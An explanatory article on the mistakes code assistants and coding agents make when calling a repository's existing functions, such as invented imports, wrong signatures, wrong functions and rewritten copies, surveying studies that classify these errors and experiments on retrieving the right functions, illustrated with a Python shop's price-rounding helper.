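# Errors language models make when reusing a codebase's existing functions

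## How a code assistant finds and calls an existing function

A code assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write or change source code on request. Simple assistants complete the line a programmer is typing. Coding agents search files, edit them and run commands in repeated steps until the task is complete. Both mostly work inside existing software, and much of the code they write depends on it. *Teaching Code LLMs to Use Autocompletion Tools in Repository-Level Code Generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 70% of the functions in real projects are not standalone, meaning they rely on other code.

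A code assistant adding a discount to an online shop's checkout, for example, will need to round prices, and the project probably already has a function for that. Calling that function keeps the rounding rule in one place, so a later correction applies to every page of the shop. The call only works if the assistant finds the function and reproduces its location, name and arguments exactly. Language models' mistakes here range from importing a file that does not exist to rewriting the function under another name. Some of these mistakes stop the program immediately, while others leave it running and may go unnoticed for months.

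### Modules, signatures and calls

A repository holds all the files of one software project, together with their history. Python, the language of most benchmarks for code generation, divides a project into modules and packages. In the terms of Python's *6. Modules*, a chapter of the official tutorial, a module is a file of definitions, and packages group modules under dotted names. The shop's repository might contain the file `shop/utils/money.py`, whose dotted name is `shop.utils.money`. It defines a helper function, which is a function meant for use by other code:

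```python
def round_price(amount: Decimal, currency: str, *, mode: str = "half_up"):
    ...
```

This line gives the function's signature, which consists of its name and its parameters, with their order and types. A full signature also states the return type, which the programmer has left out here. The function returns a `Decimal`, Python's exact type for decimal numbers. The bare asterisk means that callers must name any argument after it, as in `mode="down"`. If a caller leaves out `mode`, it defaults to `"half_up"`, which rounds half a cent up. The number of decimal places depends on the currency, with two for the euro and none for the yen.

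Code elsewhere in the shop uses the function in two moves, an import and a call:

```python
from decimal import Decimal
from shop.utils.money import round_price

price = round_price(Decimal("2.665"), "EUR")   # 2.67
```

When the interpreter (the program that executes Python code) reaches the import, it searches a list of directories, starting with the running script's, until it finds the package `shop`. It then follows the dotted name to `money.py`, executes that file if it hasn't already been imported, and makes `round_price` available under its own name.

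The Python language reference chapter *6. Expressions* describes how the interpreter matches a call's arguments to the function's parameters. The interpreter creates an empty slot for each parameter. It fills the slots from the left with the unnamed arguments, puts each named argument into the slot of the same name, and uses default values for the rest. If an argument has no slot, or a slot has neither an argument nor a default, the interpreter raises a `TypeError` and the call does not happen. For example, `round_price(amount, "EUR", "down")` fails even though each value is sensible, because `mode` can only be passed by name.

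### The four steps of reuse

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, describe an agent's work on a task as reading code, deciding what to reuse and writing new code. This section treats the check that follows as a separate step, making four in total: search, selection, writing and checking.

Search produces candidates, which may be whole files, single functions or lines of text. In the shop, a search for "price" would return `money.py`, along with templates, tests and other files. Selection narrows the candidates to the functions that matter for the task. Often the search tool ranks them and shortens the list, and the model picks from what is left. Suppose `money.py` also defines `truncate_price(amount, currency)`, which cuts off extra digits instead of rounding them. Both functions will appear in the results, but only one is right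 for the checkout.

In the writing step, the model generates the import and the call as text, so it needs the function's exact path, name and signature. Checking the code can mean running the program or its tests, or applying a static check, which examines code automatically without executing it. A coding agent usually feeds any error message back to the model for another attempt. A plain completion tool may leave the checking and correction to the programmer.

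A mistake in an early step limits the later ones. If the search never finds `money.py`, the model can only guess at a function's name or write its own version. To separate search failures from later ones, Ma and colleagues record which functions an agent reads before it writes its answer. If the agent doesn't call a function it never read, that suggests a gap in exploration, whereas not calling one it did read suggests a later problem that better search would not fix.

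### Ways of searching

Keyword search is the oldest method and still the most common. The command-line tool grep prints every line that matches a pattern. Ranking formulas such as BM25 order files by the words they share with the query and give rare words more weight. Keyword search is quick and needs little or no preparation: in *Better Call Grep*, *Better Call Grep* (2026)

Searches using commands written by a model took less than 0.02 seconds on average and located the definitions of functions and variables more accurately than embeddings did. However, grep also returns irrelevant matches, such as comments, strings and unrelated functions that share a name.

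Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the query and each piece of code into lists of numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. The search returns the pieces whose lists are closest to the query's. A request to "charge whole cents" could find `round_price` without sharing a word with it. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a query's wording can matter, using a search for the file involved in one change to pandas, a Python library for data analysis. When the query described the change in the code's own terms, the keyword-ranking method BM25 ranked the right file first and the encoder ranked it seventh. When the query was the developer's original title, which contained the words "DOC" and "docs", BM25 put documentation files at the top and the right file eighth, while the encoder ranked the right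 file first.

A third approach uses the structure of the code. A parser turns each file into a syntax tree, which a program can use to find definitions and calls. The calls between functions form a call graph. If the shop's invoice page already calls `round_price`, a search that starts from the invoice code finds the function by following that call, whatever its name. Some systems combine these methods. Of those *CodeNib* (2026) lists, SpIDER adds graph exploration to embedding search, and AIRCoder merges text, dependencies and hierarchy.

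A language server is a program that gives an editor information about code. It uses the Language Server Protocol, a Microsoft standard which, as *SWE-Master* (2026) explains, lets an editor show a function's signature, jump to its definition or list every reference to it. These operations return exact locations and structured data, while grep returns lines of text. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) recommends explaining this difference in an agent's instructions. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) had an agent list every call to each of five functions in a Python library. About a quarter of the calls it reported with grep were wrong, but none of those it reported with a language server were. With either tool, it found only about two-thirds of the true calls. Most language server queries start from a known name or position, so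 a language server is probably better for confirming the details of `round_price` than for discovering that the function exists.

In the last method, the model runs the search itself by writing a command, reading the output and choosing where to look next. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that eight search this way, using general tools such as grep and find. Only one of the 13 gave the model an embedding search to call. Some agents, including Claude Code and Codex, pass the exploration to a second agent that returns a condensed result, which keeps irrelevant material out of the main agent's input. This may work less well than an index of embeddings, which *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) reports gave better and cheaper answers to questions about a repository.

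Today's agents run their own searches as they work. *Repository-Level Prompt Generation for Large Language Models of Code* (Shrivastava, Larochelle and Tarlow, 2023), first circulated in 2022, describes an earlier method in which a classifier picked one of 63 hand-designed rules, such as "take the method names and bodies from an imported file", to fill the prompt for a single line of code.

### Why a model writes a name that does not exist

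A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the assistant appends a likely one. The probability of a whole name is the product of the steps:

P(name | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

This calculation does not use a list of the names the repository defines, so an invented name made of common fragments can easily score higher than the real one.

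Wang and colleagues give an example in which CodeLlama completes a method for registering updates. After the text `self.`, which refers to the current object, the most probable token was `_updates`, but the object has no attribute of that name. The right attribute was `_registered_updates`, which CodeLlama's vocabulary splits into six tokens, beginning with a lone underscore. An ordinary autocompletion tool, which analyzes the code, listed 68 attributes that the object did have, including the right one.

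With a popular public library, the likely continuation is often correct because the training data contains so many correct calls. But companies' internal libraries rarely appear in public training data, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *To See is Not to Master*. A model that has never seen `round_price` has still seen plenty of similar code from which to guess what the function looks like. Python's `Decimal` type, for instance, has a method that takes an argument called `rounding`, so the model could easily write `rounding="half_up"`, even though the argument in the shop's code is called `mode`.

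A model could get the right name from the repository, but its input usually holds only part of the repository. Shrivastava and colleagues worked with prompts of at most 4,072 tokens. Models now accept far longer inputs, but the repositories that Xue and colleagues searched contain up to 2,752 Python files, and an agent's input contains only what its searches and file reads add. Systems also shorten code to make it fit. Agentless, one of the agents in Rombaut's study, reduces functions to their signatures and drops the lowest-ranked files when a prompt grows too long.

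Giving the model a function's definition helps but does not guarantee a correct call. Zhang and colleagues gave a small, older model the full signature of a library function, `where(cond, a, b)`, which selects between two values based on a condition. The model wrote `where(y == 0)` and left out both values.

### Six faulty answers to one request

Suppose a programmer asks for `amount` as a rounded price in euros, and `amount` holds `Decimal("2.665")`. The correct answer imports and calls `round_price`, which returns 2.67. The table shows six incorrect answers.

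| Kind of error | Faulty answer | What Python does |
|---|---|---|
| Invented import: wrong module path | `from shop.helpers.money import round_price` | Raises `ModuleNotFoundError` |
| Invented import: invented function name | `from shop.utils.money import round_currency` | Raises `ImportError` |
| Invented method | `amount.round_to("EUR")` | Raises `AttributeError` |
| Wrong signature: invented keyword argument | `round_price(amount, "EUR", rounding="half_up")` | Raises `TypeError` |
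| Wrong function | `truncate_price(amount, "EUR")` | Runs and returns 2.66 |
| Missed reuse: rewritten copy | `def to_cents(a): return a.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), ROUND_HALF_UP)` | Runs and returns 2.67 |

According to Python's *Built-in Exceptions*, the interpreter raises `ModuleNotFoundError` when it cannot find a module, and `ImportError` when it finds the module but not the name requested from it. An `AttributeError` means that an object lacks the attribute after the dot. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) use these exceptions in much the same way to recognise what they call library hallucinations. They add that not every error is a hallucination. A syntax error, for example, breaks the rules of the language without inventing anything.

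The table's pairing of mistakes with exceptions is approximate, because the same mistake can raise different exceptions. If the code imports the whole module and then calls `money.round_currency(amount, "EUR")`, the same invented name raises an `AttributeError` instead of an `ImportError`. Counting errors by exception type would therefore put the same mistake in two categories.

Python can also raise an exception late or not at all. An invented import at the top of a file fails as soon as the file loads, but an invented method or argument fails only when Python runs that line. If the line handles refunds and no test issues one, a customer may be the first to see the error. `ModuleNotFoundError` is a subtype of `ImportError`, so code that catches `ImportError` to use a fallback will hide both kinds of invented import. Functions can also have a catch-all parameter that accepts any named argument.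 If `round_price` had one, Python would accept `rounding="half_up"` without an error. Python also doesn't check arguments against the types in a signature, so if the model swaps the amount and the currency, the call goes ahead and any failure comes from inside the function.

Neither the call to `truncate_price` nor the copy raises an exception under any of these conditions, since both are valid code. A test can expose the wrong function if it uses a number for which the two functions return different results. With 2.665 the result is a cent too low, but with 2.661 both functions return 2.66 and the test passes.

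The copy is harder still to catch because it is correct for euros. It fails when the shop starts selling in yen, which has no decimal places, or when somebody changes the rounding rule in `round_price` without knowing that a second version exists. Ma and colleagues note that a fix to duplicated code has to be made twice. They illustrate their benchmark with an agent that calls two of the functions it should reuse, rewrites two others, and passes every test. Zhang and colleagues also found that models had solved some tasks by writing equivalent code instead of using the library under test. A pass rate, the share of tests or tasks that the generated code passes, counts such answers as successes. To detect the copy, researchers have to identify which existing functions could have been reused and then check whether the new code calls them.

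## Studies that classify the errors by hand

A pass rate also doesn't show why code failed, so several research groups have read generated code and labelled its errors. Some give models a fixed list of tasks and label the answers. Because they know how many answers they read, they can calculate how often those models made each error. Others search real projects for traces of errors, such as commit messages (descriptions of saved changes to a repository) in which developers blame an AI tool for a bug. These researchers find mistakes that took up somebody's time at work, but only those that somebody noticed and wrote down.

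### Answers to set tasks

In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) labelled the output of six models on CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Python functions from real projects. For each function, the benchmark supplies a description, a reference solution, tests and the project's environment. One of the models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other five were open models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model wrote ten answers to every task, for a total of 13,800.

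Two of the researchers began with a tenth of the tasks. They ran each answer in its project, compared it with the reference solution and grouped the differences into provisional categories. Three experienced Python programmers then labelled the answers to the remaining tasks, and described any error that fitted no category so that the team could add one. The team settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often the annotators agreed. They ended up with three categories and eight subcategories:

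| Category | Subcategory | Share of all labelled hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirement conflicts (43.53%) | Functional requirement violation | 36.66% |
| | Non-functional requirement violation, such as insecure or slow code | 6.86% |
| Factual knowledge conflicts (31.91%) | Background knowledge conflicts, such as ignoring a data format's specification | 8.82% |
| | Library knowledge conflicts | 2.68% |
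| | API knowledge conflicts | 20.41% |
| Project context conflicts (24.56%) | Environment conflicts, such as using features of a newer Python version | 0.94% |
| | Dependency conflicts | 11.26% |
| | Non-code resource conflicts, such as a wrong file path | 12.36% |

Most mistakes in reusing functions fall under two of these headings. A dependency conflict occurs when the code uses a function, attribute or variable that is not defined or imported. In one task, the project had a function called `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`, but the model PanGu-α called `generate_default_schema()`, which did not exist. An API knowledge conflict occurs when the code misuses an API, the set of functions that a library or module offers to other code. For example, the model CodeGen correctly chose Python's `datetime.timedelta()` to represent a length of time, but passed it a `year` argument, which it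 does not accept.

The percentages are shares of the errors that the annotators found, not of the answers. About one error in nine was a dependency conflict. The subcategories also do not match the distinctions that matter for reuse. API knowledge conflicts include wrong signatures and wrong functions, but also missing checks and poor exception handling. Invented imports are split across subcategories. For example, the researchers classified CodeGen's attempt to use a missing package called `_lfu_cache` as an environment conflict. No subcategory covers missed reuse.

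Given only a function's signature and description, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the tests on 10.4% of first attempts, and no other model tested passed on more than about 3%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models had to guess the project's names, which current agents can look up.

*BC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 101 tasks in AL, a specialised language for business software. In one series of 505 attempts, 176 failed, but only 10 of those failures (5.7%) were patches that did not build. An invented function would normally stop an AL program from compiling, so few of the submitted patches can have contained one. The researchers also labelled the wrong solutions by hand, task by task, and attributed 2 of them (8%) to a wrong language construct or API. Their other labels included incomplete fixes and incorrect business logic. The languages, tasks and models differ too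 much from those of 2024 to measure a trend. Still, the low number of failed builds suggests that invented names account for few of the failures when an agent works in a compiled language.

Looking things up does not remove the problem for every model. Borghoff, Minas and Schopp (2025), in *Learning to Code with Context*, built an assistant for students who were extending a Battleship game written in Java. It ran on the university's own computers and could find a class's file in the repository, read it and list its methods. The researchers gave it two tasks, adding 3D models for the ships and adding background music with its own switch in the menu. They tried one model with 15 different sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and then six models with the same settings. They read all the answers and drew up a catalogue of 12 kinds of defect, three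 of which concern reuse:

- *Hallucination*: the code refers to a type that does not exist, or calls a method that an existing type does not have.
- *Integration omission*: the code fails to use existing functions or code paths when it extends a feature.
- *Code duplication*: several methods repeat the same logic with small variations.

Hallucinations, nearly all of them invented methods, appeared with 14 of the 15 sampling settings and five of the six models. The sixth model, the smallest, never produced a complete solution. Integration omissions were rarer, appearing with three of the settings and one of the models.

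Borghoff and colleagues excluded one common error from these counts. A model's first answer often named the right class but made up its contents, and the model corrected itself once somebody told it to fetch the file. The counts therefore cover only mistakes that remained after the model had read the code. They are also too small to rank the models or the settings, since each configuration ran once on each task. The catalogue is more useful than the counts because it lists missed reuse as a separate type of error, which the 2024 categories do not.

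Any new text in the game's menu needs an entry in a resource file. The logs also show that almost every configuration of the assistant left this entry out, even though the assistant had retrieved the documentation about it. Better search would not have helped, as with the agents that read a function and then did not call it.

### Phantom symbols and misplaced members

The term "invented method" covers two mistakes that need different checks. Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Hallucination Inspector*, which presents a static check that compares generated code with a library's documentation. They studied 51 Android tasks in API migration, in which a programmer replaces an outdated call with its successor. Each prompt named both the old function and the new one, so the models only had to write the code around the new call, such as creating the objects it takes as arguments.

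One task was to replace a call that sets an audio stream's type. The old function takes a number, but the new one takes an `AudioAttributes` object, which the program has to assemble with a helper called a builder. The model's answer looked convincing but contained two errors. It used the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist, although `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` does. It also called `setStreamType` on the builder, but that method belongs to an older class.

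Tileria and colleagues call the constant a phantom symbol, meaning a class, constant, import or static method that the documentation does not contain. (A static method is called on a class instead of on an object.) The call to `setStreamType` is a misplaced member, a real method on the wrong kind of object. They also define invented members, which are methods that exist nowhere. In the shop's code, importing `round_currency` would be a phantom symbol and calling `amount.round_to("EUR")` an invented member. Calling `quantize`, a real method of Python's `Decimal`, on an ordinary floating-point number would be a misplaced member.

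A program can detect a phantom symbol by looking for the name in a list. This fails for a misplaced member, because its name is in the list. The program first has to work out the type of the object the code is calling the method on, which may mean following a chain of several calls.

Two of the researchers labelled the answers of two open models by hand:

| Model | Invalid migrations (of 51) | Migrations with a hallucination | Phantom symbols | Misplaced or invented members |
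|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 32 | 26 | 15 | 28 |
| Codestral (22 billion parameters) | 36 | 21 | 12 | 25 |

About two-thirds of the inventions were methods that the object did not have. These are true rates, but they come from two fairly small models on tasks chosen for being awkward. The researchers preferred migrations that required new objects and different arguments over simple renames.

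### Competing definitions of hallucination

All these studies use the word "hallucination", which comes from research on models that write ordinary text. They define it differently, and the choice of definition can change which model looks worse.

Tileria and colleagues count a symbol as a hallucination only if it does not exist in the documentation. They classify the use of a real function or constant in the wrong place as "API misuse". By these definitions, Qwen2.5 had hallucinations in 26 migrations and Codestral in 21. However, Codestral produced more invalid migrations overall, with 36 against 32 for Qwen2.5.

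Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, define hallucination differently, as code that openly contradicts an established fact from the task description, the surrounding code or general knowledge. They exclude syntax errors, incomplete answers and faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, the task description says that the term at position 1 of a number sequence is 3. One answer sets that term to 1, which is a hallucination because it contradicts the description. Another answer follows the description but tries to use a later term before calculating it. They call this a reasoning error, although the program is just as broken. They do count useless statements as hallucinations, even though these may do no harm.

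With this definition, they labelled 3,120 answers from five models, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They found 1,212 hallucinations in 1,134 of the answers, or 36%. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Models produced about 21 hallucinations per 100 answers on the standalone exercises from HumanEval, compared with about 39 on the Python repository tasks from CoderEval and 51 on the Java ones. This gap is what one would expect if models often guess at code they cannot see, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

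In Liu and colleagues' study, the largest class relevant to reuse was wrong knowledge of a library or project, with 25.99% of the hallucinations. References to undefined variables made up another 16.91%. Neither figure is comparable with the 11.26% for dependency conflicts in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study, even though both teams used CoderEval's Python tasks, because the two studies group errors differently. Zhang and colleagues put undefined variables and invented project functions in the same class. Liu and colleagues separate them, but combine mistakes about the project with mistakes about public libraries.

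*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 60 papers, uses one of the broader definitions of hallucination: plausible output that relies on elements that are fabricated, non-existent or unsupported by the context. Its examples include a bubble sort where the user asked for a merge sort, and an algorithm that is too slow for its purpose. According to Gao and colleagues, a hallucination differs from an ordinary mistake in that the model is confident without good reason, though they concede that the two are hard to tell apart. This is especially hard when labelling finished code, which doesn't record the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues cite a still broader definition that includes any code with a defect, even a security flaw or a line that never runs.

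The next table applies three of the definitions to the kinds of error in the shop example. The placements are approximate because one mistake can fit more than one class.

| Kind of error | Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Liu and colleagues | Tileria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented import | Environment or dependency conflict | Library or project knowledge | Phantom symbol |
| Invented method | Dependency conflict | Library or project knowledge | Misplaced or invented member |
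| Wrong signature | API knowledge conflict | Library or project knowledge | A hallucination if no method of that name takes such arguments |
| Wrong function | API knowledge conflict | Requirement conflict, if it is obvious | API misuse, which is not a hallucination |
| Missed reuse | No class | No class | No class |

A statement such as "a third of the answers contained hallucinations" therefore means little without the definition. Counts of one specific error, such as calls to functions that do not exist, are easier to compare. The last row also shows that none of the three definitions covers a correct copy of an existing function. Such a copy doesn't invent or contradict anything, so researchers studying hallucinations have no reason to record it.

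### Commits, conversations and interviews

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sorts complaints from people who work with generated code into 87 types of problem. The complaints come from three sources and cover more than hallucinations.

The researchers first searched GitHub for commit messages from January 2022 to October 2025 that combined a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase that assigns blame and the name of an AI tool. A typical match would be a message about fixing a bug that Copilot had introduced. The search returned 914 commits, and at least two people inspected each one. They discarded 485 as false matches, many of them ambiguous. "Fix bugs by Cursor", for instance, could mean that Cursor had caused the bugs or found them. Another 131 commits were no longer available and 68 were duplicates, which left 230.

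The second source was a set of 6,491 ChatGPT conversations that programmers had linked to on GitHub. The researchers kept those that contained code, had 2 to 19 exchanges and included an apology from the model, such as "You're right!" That left 299 conversations with a total of 1,863 exchanges, of which 453 showed strong evidence of a mistake in the code the model had just written.

Finally, they interviewed 17 practitioners and 3 researchers who use AI coding tools, and labelled 185 passages in which the interviewees described problems. The table gives the counts from the paper's diagram for the types closest to reuse errors. For functions or attributes that do not exist, the diagram gives 68, but the paper's text gives 69.

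| Type of problem | Commits | Conversations | Interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function or attribute that does not exist | 15 | 47 | 6 | 68 |
| Missing import | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| Incorrect import or namespace | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong parameters | 16 | 12 | 4 | 32 |
| Wrong API | 8 | 23 | 5 | 36 |
| Duplicated or unneeded code | 7 | 9 | 10 | 26 |

Code with a missing import uses something that exists but doesn't import it, so the error is different from an invented import. "Wrong parameters" also covers more than wrong signatures. In one conversation, the model wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key, but the program reacted to the letter T instead. The call was valid, because the function exists and accepts the number 20, but it checked for the wrong key.

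In a repository called TypeAgent, Copilot wrote a call to `selectRelevantChunks()` that should have been a call to `selectChunks()`. The developer first thought the call had a type error and only later realised it used the wrong function. Tufano and colleagues count this as a wrong API rather than an invented one because both functions exist. In the commit message, the developer also blamed their own poor reviewing, though a reviewer could easily miss the mistake when the names are so similar.

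In another case, ChatGPT called `getElement` on the type `Exprs::Tuple`, which has no such method. When the developer reported the error, ChatGPT admitted the mistake and suggested several replacements, which led to more errors of the same kind. A few exchanges later, the original problem recurred when ChatGPT called `getAnElement()`, which the type does not have either. The error messages identified the wrong names but did not give the right one, so each correction was another guess that the developer had to test.

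The study also includes missed reuse. One developer complained that ChatGPT had written a component called `PromptDescriptorViewer` a second time inside another part of the program instead of reusing the existing one. The researchers classified this as duplicated code, along with simpler cases such as the same statement twice in a row, so an unknown number of the 26 instances in that category are true missed reuses. A related category, "Did not use available API", matches the error more closely. Half of the interviewees mentioned duplication, making it far more prominent in the interviews than in the commits.

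The sources also differ in how often two of the errors appear, probably because people catch them at different times. Functions that do not exist account for about 10% of the faulty exchanges in conversations and 7% of the commits, while wrong parameters account for 3% of the exchanges and 7% of the commits. An invented function usually fails as soon as somebody compiles or runs the code, often while the conversation is still open. A wrong argument that the function accepts can go unnoticed until after the code is in the repository. However, the numbers are small, and the conversations all come from ChatGPT, while the commits concern many tools.

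None of these percentages measures how often AI tools make errors such as inventing a function, because neither the commits nor the conversations show how much generated code was correct. Programmers also fix many bugs without mentioning an AI in the commit message, so a search of commit messages misses those errors. The apology filter overrepresents errors because it selects conversations that went wrong. Tufano and colleagues tested this by reading 30 conversations without an apology and found relevant problems in only two, compared with 21 of 30 long conversations with an apology.

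The same test supports the list of types, since the list already covered every problem in those 60 conversations. New types also became rarer: the first 100 commits produced one about every six commits, while the last batch of conversations produced one every 88 exchanges. The boundaries between types are less clear. Before discussing their disagreements, two people labelling the same commit chose exactly the same labels in 40% of cases and agreed on at least the broadest category in 65%.

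The main gain over studies of benchmark tasks is a wider variety of errors. Tufano and colleagues compared their list of 87 error types with five earlier lists, most of them based on such tasks, and each earlier list covered between 19% and 30% of the types.

### Pull requests by coding agents

Most of the complaints above concern tools that answer questions or complete code. Coding agents also submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people review before they enter a repository. Reviewers' comments and decisions are public in open projects, and several research groups used them in 2026 to study why agents' work fails.

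*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined about 33,000 pull requests by five agents. Those that projects did not accept tended to be larger, touch more files and fail the project's automatic builds and tests. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) identified 14 reasons for rejected bug fixes. Failed builds or tests accounted for 21 rejections (6.9%), while 53 pull requests (17.3%) were closed automatically because nobody had responded to them. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that the reasons also vary by agent. Failed tests caused 50 of the 91 unaccepted fixes by OpenAI's Codex, but inactivity was the main cause for the agent Devin.

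These labels are too coarse for counting reuse errors. A failed test could come from an invented method, a wrong argument, a call to the wrong function, or a fault unrelated to existing code. A pull request closed for inactivity may contain no error.

Review comments come closer to the subject. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked for comments that mention existing code outside the proposed change. In one example, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to `async_evaluate_dataframe`, a function defined in a file the agent had not touched. Because there were so many comments, Farrag used a program instead of human labellers to compare the names in each comment with the contents of the repository before the change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named something outside the change.

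That figure includes more than missed reuse, because a reviewer may also mention existing code when the new code should follow its conventions or belongs in the same place. The program misses many references, so the true share is probably higher. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in a repository. Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar link with repository size, and the evidence did not establish a robust difference between agents and people. Farrag had suspected that agents would need more of these pointers, because an agent works from the part of a repository that it is given or finds. The comments may also leave out much of what agents overlook, because reviewers do not remark on everything.

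Some evidence suggests that reviewers let missed reuse pass. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found more redundant code in agents' pull requests than in people's, specifically code that does the same job as other code but is written differently. Reviewers nevertheless reacted less negatively to the agents' contributions. The finding comes from a single Python project, according to Farrag, so it may not hold elsewhere. If it does, missed reuse will rarely appear in commit messages and review comments, however often it happens, because a reviewer who doesn't know about the existing function sees only new code that works.

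## Experiments on selecting the relevant functions

Finished code rarely shows whether the search missed an existing function or the model saw it and didn't use it, so some researchers study selection directly. They record which functions a system picks for a task and compare them with the functions the task needs.

### Ranking and naming

A system can select functions by ranking or by naming. A ranking tool scores the functions in an index, a list that a program has compiled from the repository, and returns the highest-scoring ones. It can miss the right function, but it returns only functions that exist, as long as the index is up to date. In naming, a language model writes the names of the functions it selects. Because it generates each name token by token, it can shorten, alter or make up a name, even when its input includes the full list.

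Three measures describe the result. Let N be the set of functions the task needs, S the set of names the system selects, and I the set of names in the index.

- *Selection recall* = |S ∩ N| / |N|, the share of the needed functions that the system selected.
- *Selection precision* = |S ∩ N| / |S|, the share of the selected names that the task needs.
- *Invalid-name rate* = |S − I| / |S|, the share of the selected names that are not in the index.

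Suppose the shop's checkout needs three existing functions: `round_price`, `find_discount` and `convert_currency`. A keyword search returns ten functions, including the first two. A model that selects functions by writing their names lists `round_price`, `find_discount`, `truncate_price`, `convert_curr` and `get_tax_rule`, but `convert_curr` and `get_tax_rule` do not exist.

| Selector | Names selected | Recall | Precision | Invalid-name rate |
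|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 10 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/10 = 20% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Model writing names | 5 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Same model, after a program deletes unknown names | 3 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% | 0/3 = 0% |

The model looks better than the search when judged only by recall and precision, but it invented two of its five names. Deleting those names raises precision but leaves recall unchanged. For example, `convert_curr` is probably a mistake for `convert_currency`, and deleting it does not add the correct name.

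Researchers usually define the needed functions as those the original developer's code uses. This can understate a selector's quality, because a different function may work equally well.

### Ranking by text and by dependency

In *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured recall and precision on RepoExec and DevEval, two benchmarks in which a model writes one missing Python function in a real project. They compared BM25 and embedding search with their own method, which predicts the missing function's dependencies (the functions, classes and variables it will use).

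To train the model, the researchers collected functions from 2,864 GitHub repositories. They paired each function's signature and description with every item in the same file and in the files which that file imports, then labelled each pair by whether the function used the item. For each new pair, the trained model estimates the probability that the function will use the item, and the system keeps every item with a probability above 0.25.

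| Method | Recall, RepoExec | Precision, RepoExec | Recall, DevEval | Precision, DevEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 54% | 8% | 57% | 12% |
| Embedding search | 55% | 8% | 52% | 11% |
| Dependency prediction | 92% | 11% | 89% | 16% |

Searches for similar text miss so much because a helper function doesn't have to resemble the code that calls it. The shop's invoice code may look like its checkout code, but `round_price` looks like neither. Variables, which include constants and settings, were even harder to find. On RepoExec, BM25 retrieved 65% of the needed functions but only 32% of the needed variables. For all three methods, at most about one in six retrieved items was needed. Le-Anh and colleagues accept this low precision because they consider a missing dependency far more damaging than some irrelevant code.

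The large gain in recall made little difference to the finished code. On RepoExec, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder used 52.2% of the needed dependencies with dependency prediction, compared with 49.7% with BM25. Its first attempts passed the tests on 22.0% of tasks, up from 20.8%, and the pass rate on DevEval hardly changed. Finding the right functions is clearly only part of the difficulty for a model this small. Combining the two methods worked best, with a pass rate of 23.3% on RepoExec, perhaps because BM25 finds similar functions that show how to call the helpers.

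How a system divides the code before searching it mattered more. Many systems cut files into chunks of fixed length, which can split a function in two. Le-Anh and colleagues compared BM25 on overlapping chunks of 2,048 tokens with BM25 on whole functions, classes and variables. With whole units, the same 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 20.8% on RepoExec and from 8.5% to 16.7% on DevEval.

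One of their examples shows how a model can invent a method when the search misses the one it needs. The task was to complete the function `_list_existing`, which needed the `exists` method of a `FileSystem` object. The search over chunks retrieved code showing two of the object's other methods, `isdir` and `listdir`, but not `exists`. The model then called `filesystem.isfile(path)`. The name is plausible given `isdir`, but the object has no such method, and Python raised an `AttributeError`. The invalid-name rate of the selection was zero because the retrieved methods were all real, and the model invented `isfile` only when it wrote the code. A single case cannot show how often this happens.

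### Ranking with the help of draft code

A search by description can fail to distinguish functions that do nearly the same thing. *TICoder* (Nan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must hide passwords and other sensitive entries in a configuration. The search returns a function that hides them too leniently, although the project also has a strict one. In the shop, `round_price` and `truncate_price` could be confused in the same way.

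TICoder tries to tell such functions apart by comparing code as well as descriptions. A model first splits the task into at most five steps, using the task's test cases as a guide to what the code should do. It then writes a short piece of draft code for each step. The system turns the steps, drafts, function descriptions and function bodies into embeddings, and scores every function in the repository for every step:

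score = α × similarity(step, description) + (1 − α) × similarity(draft, function body)

The function with the highest score becomes the candidate for that step. On CoderEval, the best value of α was 0.8 for Python and 0.6 for Java, so descriptions had more weight than code in both languages. Nan and colleagues suggest that behaviour is easier to infer from code in Java than in Python because Java programs declare their types.

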